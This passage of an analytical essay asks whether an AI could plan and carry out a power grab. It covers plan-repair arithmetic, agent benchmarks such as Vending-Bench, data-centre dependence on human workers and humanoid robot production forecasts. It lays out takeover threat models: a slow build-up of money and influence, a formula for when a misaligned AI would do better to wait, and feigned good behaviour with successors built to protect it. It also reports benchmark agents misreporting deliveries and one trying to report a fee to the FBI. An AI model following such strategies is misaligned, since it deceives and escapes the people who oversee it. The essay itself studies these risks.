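Mission command shares Brooks's preference for fast decisions close to the action. But it works only if subordinates understand the goal, whereas Allen's obstacle-avoiding layer had no information about where the robot was going. Mission command is more like Gat's three-layer robots, with a planner at the top and a fast controller at the bottom. The Prussians delegated decisions where the enemy could interfere, but planned closely where they controlled the machinery. Moltke's staff planned the railway timetables for moving troops in great detail, because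 the order in which trains use a single track can't be worked out on the spot.

An AI could give its subordinates the same freedom, but they would need to be competent and share its purpose. Copies of the AI might suffice for computer work. In August 2026 METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported that AI agents had coordinated with one another on a large scale. For physical work, the AI would need people who knew what it was trying to achieve, and some of them might object.

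### Repairing a plan

Brooks's strongest complaint about planning was that it took too long, but strategy allows much more time for it. A company that reviews its prices once a week could fit more than 2,000 of the old robots' five-minute planning cycles between reviews.

Strategists also get most of their information from text and numbers in accounts, contracts, laws and reports. A president sees very little of the country in person. An AI is therefore at less of a disadvantage in running a company or a campaign than in picking up a glass.

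The greatest advantage of having time is that a planner can revise. Suppose a strategy has 20 steps, each of which goes as predicted 90% of the time, and any failure ruins the whole thing. The chance of success is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12, or 12%

Now suppose that the planner notices each failure and can repair four out of five. A step then works out 90% of the time at the first attempt and another 8% of the time after a repair, so the chance of success is

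(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8)^20 = 0.98^20 ≈ 0.67, or 67%

The strategy is more than five times as likely to succeed, even though the planner's predictions are no better than before. Being unable to predict twenty steps ahead therefore does not make it impossible to carry out a twenty-step strategy.

Even with repairs, the chance of success falls back to 12% at 104 steps. Repairing four in five failures therefore lets a planner go about five times as far at the same risk. For a 90% chance of completing even 20 steps, the planner would have to repair about 95% of failures.

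The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but they often aren't. If a strategy rests on a false belief about how people will behave, many steps may fail for the same reason, and the planner may repair them in the same wrong way. People also react to plans, whereas a block of wood doesn't change its behaviour when a robot models it. For example, competitors cut their prices and voters resent manipulation.

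The most doubtful assumption is that the planner finds out about failures. In 1958, during China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who were afraid to disappoint their superiors exaggerated their harvests. The government announced a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, though the true figure was around 200 million. It continued to take grain from villages that had none to spare, and tens of millions of people died in the resulting famine. The planners could have revised their policy much earlier, but they had made it dangerous for anyone to tell them the truth. An AI that depended on reports from frightened or dishonest people would have the same problem, and it couldn't check those reports in person.

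### Agents that plan and act by turns

Early on, developers of AI agents adopted a compromise between planning and reacting. In *ReAct*, Shunyu Yao and colleagues (2022) had a language model write a short piece of reasoning, take an action, read the result and then reason again. They tested it on household tasks in a text-based game, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. The best version completed 71% of the tasks, compared with 45% for the same model without written reasoning. This supports Vera and Simon's view that some planning helps even when an agent can respond to each event as it happens.

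Alternating between reasoning and action did slightly worse than reasoning alone on one set of factual questions, partly because useless search results misled the model. But it has since become the usual way to build agents. Such an agent isn't much like a sense-model-plan-act robot, so we can learn little about it from evidence that Shakey's design was brittle.

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tests whether agents can keep this up over a long period. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. None of these decisions is difficult, but the agent has to make them sensibly for months of simulated time.

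The best of the original models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 in money and stock, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the task. But its five attempts varied widely, and in the worst it ended with less than it started with. Models often went wrong by acting as if an order had arrived when it hadn't. When they failed to restock the machine, some misinterpreted what had happened and never recovered. In one run, Claude treated the business as closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

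In these failures, the agent made a plan but didn't repair it. It could have checked whether the goods had arrived, as a person probably would have. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and the point at which the model's memory for earlier messages filled up, so a full memory alone doesn't explain them.

Later models improved quickly. In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version, which lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished it with an average of about $5,500. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about $8,000, and newer models have probably done better. Agents can now stay on course for much longer, but $8,000 is still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn in a year.

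The simulation also leaves out most of what concerned Suchman, Hayek and Scott. Everything the agent needs to know arrives as text, and its orders appear in the machine without passing through people who might misunderstand them. The agents that ran Andon Labs' real shop and café didn't have these advantages.

### Slow gains and sudden plots

The critique of central planning therefore applies only weakly to strategies that are carried out mostly through text, get quick and reliable feedback, and allow mistakes to be corrected. Examples include trading, running an online business, lobbying and managing a portfolio of lawsuits. An AI may still be bad at these, but not because it lacks a complete model of the world, since human traders and lobbyists lack one too.

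The critique has more force when the important facts are local and unwritten, as in farming or building a factory in an unfamiliar place. An AI can delegate such decisions to people who know the place, as a sensible government would, but it then depends on their judgement as well as their labour. Strategies that take decades to show results are difficult for a different reason, which is that the planner may repeat a mistake many times before discovering it, as the German foresters did. Slow feedback affects humans and machines equally, so it limits an AI's ability to run a society more than its ability to compete with people for control of one.

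A secret attempt to seize power within a few days is probably the most vulnerable. Many things have to go right in a short time, opponents are trying to stop it, and a single visible failure may alert them, leaving little chance to fix mistakes. Such a plot is much closer to the 12% case than to the 67% one. An AI that built up money, contracts and influence over several years could recover from most of its mistakes and wouldn't need to predict the whole course of events to end up powerful.

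## What would an AI still need human labour for, and for how long?

An AI that built up influence over several years would need its computers to keep running throughout, and people do most of the skilled physical work that this requires. An AI that understood this would have a practical reason to keep those people alive and willing to work. How long that reason lasts depends on when robots can do the work and how quickly factories can build enough of them.

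### What keeps a data centre running

Few people work in a data centre once it is finished. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that about 1,500 people were building the Stargate site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, and that it would need about 100 permanent staff.

The staff have plenty to repair. Meta reported in 2024 that faults had interrupted the training of its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 graphics chips 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Of these faults, 220 were in the chips or their memory. Software restarted the training almost every time with little human help, but it couldn't repair broken machines. If each of the 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the site would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year, enough to lose half of them in just over seven years. The true rate is probably lower, because some faults disappear when a machine restarts.

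An AI could therefore run for years without new chips. A power failure would be much more urgent, because backup generators usually have fuel for only a day or two. Without cooling, the chips would overheat within minutes.

| Link | What machines already do | What still takes skilled hands |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance supply and demand, open breakers | Repairing lines, turbines and transformers |
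| Cooling | Adjust fans and pumps | Fixing leaks, replacing worn pumps |
| Servers | Move work away from failed machines | Replacing chips, cables and power supplies |
| Chip factories | Carry and process silicon wafers | Installing, adjusting and repairing the equipment |
| Mines | Drive some of the trucks and drills | Servicing machinery, dealing with rockfalls and floods |
| Transport | Steer ships on open water, move some containers | Driving most trucks, maintaining engines, securing cargo |

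Roughly 120,000 people install and repair power lines in the United States. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024, and about 1.9 million seafarers crew the world's merchant ships. These people serve everyone else too, so their total isn't an estimate of how many an AI would need. For some work, skill is a tighter limit than the number of workers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it sends engineers to customers' factories to install and maintain them.

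The supply chain also has weak points in mining. Most of the world's purest quartz, which chipmakers use in the containers for molten silicon, comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024. Chip production continued because manufacturers had stocks and the mines reopened within weeks, but a much longer stoppage would have been serious.

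### The dependence argument

These facts suggest an argument for why even an AI with bad intentions might leave people alone:

1. Most long-term goals require an AI to keep running, or at least to have successors that share its goals.
2. It can keep running only if a great many people keep working.
3. An attack that killed those people, or made them stop, would eventually shut the AI down.
4. The AI therefore has a reason not to attack while it needs them.

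Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) could move against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

Needing human labour may give an AI a reason not to attack people, but it doesn't make the AI unable to. An AI that can't act on the physical world can't attack anyone, whatever it wants, but one that can act and can't yet sustain itself could still help to start a war or black out a region, even if its own computers stopped a week later. Dependence would deter it only if it cared about what happened afterwards and understood how much it needed people. It wouldn't deter an AI with a short-term goal, or one obeying a person who wanted destruction for its own sake.

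### Directing people, keeping a few, or waiting

An AI that needs workers could also control them. A mine owner depends on miners but may still treat them badly, especially if they can't all stop work together. In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario, many displaced workers move to special economic zones for very high pay, and an AI called Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories. Those factories produce the robots that make the workers unnecessary, so in this scenario the AI's need for human labour protects people only temporarily.

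An AI might keep alive only the people whose labour it needs, but at present that is probably a very large number. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that maintaining modern technology takes at least 100 million people. An AI could do the design and office work itself, so it would need fewer. But the remaining technicians would still need food, housing and doctors, and no single country currently makes advanced chips without foreign equipment or materials. An attack that killed most people would also be hard to target precisely enough to spare the workers the AI needed.

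Waiting is the most troubling reply, because it accepts the dependence argument and uses it to explain why an AI might behave well for years. Suppose that an AI has a chance *a* of surviving a break with people now and a higher chance *b* after *T* years of robot building. Each year that it waits, there is a chance *r* that people discover its aims or replace it. Waiting gives it the better chance of survival if

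(1 − r)^T × b > a

If *a* is 5%, *b* is 90% and *T* is ten years, waiting is better as long as the yearly risk is below about 25%. If *a* rises to 40%, waiting is better only below about 8%. So the more robots can already do, the weaker the reason for patience becomes. (The percentages are invented.)

AI companies now replace their leading models within months, so a model that cares only about itself would gain nothing from a ten-year wait. Waiting makes sense only if later models share its aims. In AI 2027, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect it. A later system, Consensus-1, waits so long before betraying people that most of them think its developers succeeded in giving it good goals. Good behaviour from an AI that still needs people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer does.

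### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI's dependence on human labour could end quickly without a sudden invention. In their account, AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. AI also improves the software and design of robots, until robots can assemble other robots and build the factories, power plants and mines that supply them. Growth then no longer depends on how many people are available. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such an economy could copy itself about once a year with existing physical technology. They think very small machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, though this is much more speculative.

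AI 2027 supports a similar estimate by noting that a car plant produces about its own weight in cars within a year. The comparison is weak because a car plant doesn't make its own presses, steel or electricity.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does include those inputs. Binder used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each holds. He then calculated how fast the whole system could expand if machines did all the work and every industry put its spare output into growth. He found that it could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

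How fast a machine economy grows depends heavily on how much of its output is reinvested. Suppose 100 machines can make another 100 in a year, after repairing themselves and producing their own materials. If all the new machines go to work, the total doubles in a year. If people take half the output for houses and other goods, the total grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months, which matches Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half its output. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to work in extra factories.

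Binder's result depends on machines being able to do the work. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work already includes spatial reasoning and real-time control. He adds that teleoperated machines have done skilled work for decades, so the hardware is good enough. Neither his argument nor Russ Tedrake's similar one covers tasks that teleoperators also fail at. Binder says current AI is not close to doing everything a remote worker can.

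He also considers what would happen if machines couldn't do one task in 20. People freed from the other tasks could do it, so output could grow 20-fold before anyone ran short of workers. That assumes people can switch jobs easily, but the leftover tasks might well be ones that take years to learn, such as maintaining ASML's machines. Even if Binder is right about growth, an AI that still needed people for one essential task in 20 would depend on them. It would need fewer of them, though, and a smaller group is easier to pay, watch or threaten.

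Before any of this, the AI would probably need more workers. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction crews at first, and he thinks more people might work in factories during the boom. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

### From a million robots to a billion

A million robots would become about a billion after ten doublings. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months. Even at the slower rate, factories would have to build about 500 million robots in the final year, more than five times the number of motor vehicles the world now builds annually.

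But an AI may not need a billion robots to sustain itself. A robot that worked round the clock would work 168 hours a week, about the same as four people working 40 hours each. If robots were as skilled as people, roughly 24 million of them could do the work of Stross's 100 million people. Growing from one million robots to 24 million takes fewer than five doublings. Stross's guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but ten times as many robots would take only about three more doublings. At these rates, the number of robots needed matters less than when they become good enough to start.

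Wear slows growth in the number of robots. If factories build as many robots each year as already exist, but 30% of the old ones break beyond repair, the total grows by 70% a year, so ten doublings take 13 years instead of 10.

### How many humanoids there are

Nobody has a million humanoid robots to start with. The research firm Omdia estimates that roughly 13,000 were shipped in 2025 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), while another firm, IDC, puts the figure at about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* cites a report that more than 20,000 were made that year, only about 10% of them for real-world work.

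Output has since grown quickly. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives about 19,100 shipments for the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, so shipments doubled about every six months. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the half-year figure above 22,000 and forecasts more than 50,000 for the whole year. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a claim by the head of a Chinese industry body that China alone shipped over 40,000 in six months. These counts differ so much that they probably include different machines.

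Most of these robots don't replace anyone's labour. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and data collection still accounted for more than 60% of shipments. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots in half a year. Factories can make many robots before any of them can do work such as repairing a transformer. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that the Chinese company PrimeBOT made its second 5,000 robots in two weeks, but these are consumer products that start at about $3,000.

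Forecasters expect the growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030, a growth rate of nearly 95% a year. That would bring the total ever shipped to about a million by the end of that year. If the same growth somehow continued and no robots wore out, the total would pass a billion around 2041.

Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in October 2026, and Elon Musk wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That would be about a million a year, twice IDC's forecast for the whole world three years later. Tesla hasn't disclosed its current output. In the AI 2027 scenario, a million new robots of various kinds are built every month by the end of 2028.

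### Gears, hands and magnets

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines what would limit production if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The tightest limit is on precision *reducers*, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year. A humanoid needs about six, so a year's entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids, with none left for other machines.

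Reducers are easier to make than chips, so supply can grow. Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoids a year factories could make by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They assume that ordinary human managers run the factories and that robots don't yet help much in building other robots. AI 2027 assumes the opposite on both points, which explains part of the difference between the two estimates.

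Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, according to one estimate. These numbers are small for the world economy, so a shortage of people to assemble robots is unlikely to delay the build-out for long. The estimate leaves out the people who mine the metals and make the parts.

Hands are a harder problem. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the hands are the most difficult. Denain and Rivière estimate that hands as complicated as Tesla's, with about 50 actuators each, could triple the number of reducers a robot needs. The supply of good hands is still small. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reports that AgiLink, a leading maker, has produced just over 15,000 dexterous hands, enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots.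 Simple grippers may be enough for warehouses, but probably not for all the work in a chip factory.

Robot hands also wear out. Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* reports that Musk said there was no point in selling a robot that breaks down within weeks. If a hand survived a million grasps and made one every ten seconds, it would last about a year on eight-hour shifts, or less than four months working round the clock.

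Better AI would help engineers design a more durable robot hand, but they would still have to test whether it lasted. Testing a thousand hands for nine hours each provides 9,000 hours of data but reveals little about a gear that starts to crack after six months. Engineers can speed up such tests with heavier loads, though these may cause different failures from normal use. Software is easier to improve in parallel, and Tesla plans to do this by having 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks.

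Raw materials could cause delays even if the world has enough of them. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists limited supplies of rare-earth magnets from China among the project's unsolved problems. Binder argues that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. That is a good answer to worries about high prices but not about an export ban, because a motor designed around a magnet won't run without one. Engineers can redesign motors and companies can open mines elsewhere, but both take time.

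Permits and construction matter for the same reason. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant can take six to ten months. The governments in AI 2027 waive the usual rules in their special zones. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out without stopping it, because factories would move to whichever states or countries allowed them. He may be right about robot factories, but power lines and mines are much harder to move.

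### When robots might do most physical work

Current forecasts of broadly capable robots differ by decades, partly because people mean different things by "capable". Tesla now expects to deliver Optimus to outside customers in late 2027. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) attributes the delays to the robot's hands, durability and AI. A delivered robot may do only a few repetitive jobs. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario than AI 2027, household robots become about as reliable and popular between 2028 and 2030 as Waymo's taxis were in 2025. People in some places would use them, but most homes would still not have one.

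The International Federation of Robotics is more cautious and doesn't expect humanoids to be widely adopted as universal helpers in factories or homes in the near or medium term. It does expect ordinary industrial robots to use AI widely within five to ten years. Its members sell those robots, so they have some interest in this view, but the history of the field supports it. Brooks points out that manipulation was already very hard for Heinrich Ernst, who built a computer-controlled hand in 1961. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AI with human-level cognitive skills will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

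Household robots are also a poor guide to when an AI could do without people. A robot that loads dishwashers could transform the market for domestic help while chip factories still relied on human engineers. An AI's independence would come later than the first generally useful robot, because robots would have to learn every essential repair, including the rarest, and be able to do it with no experienced person left to ask.
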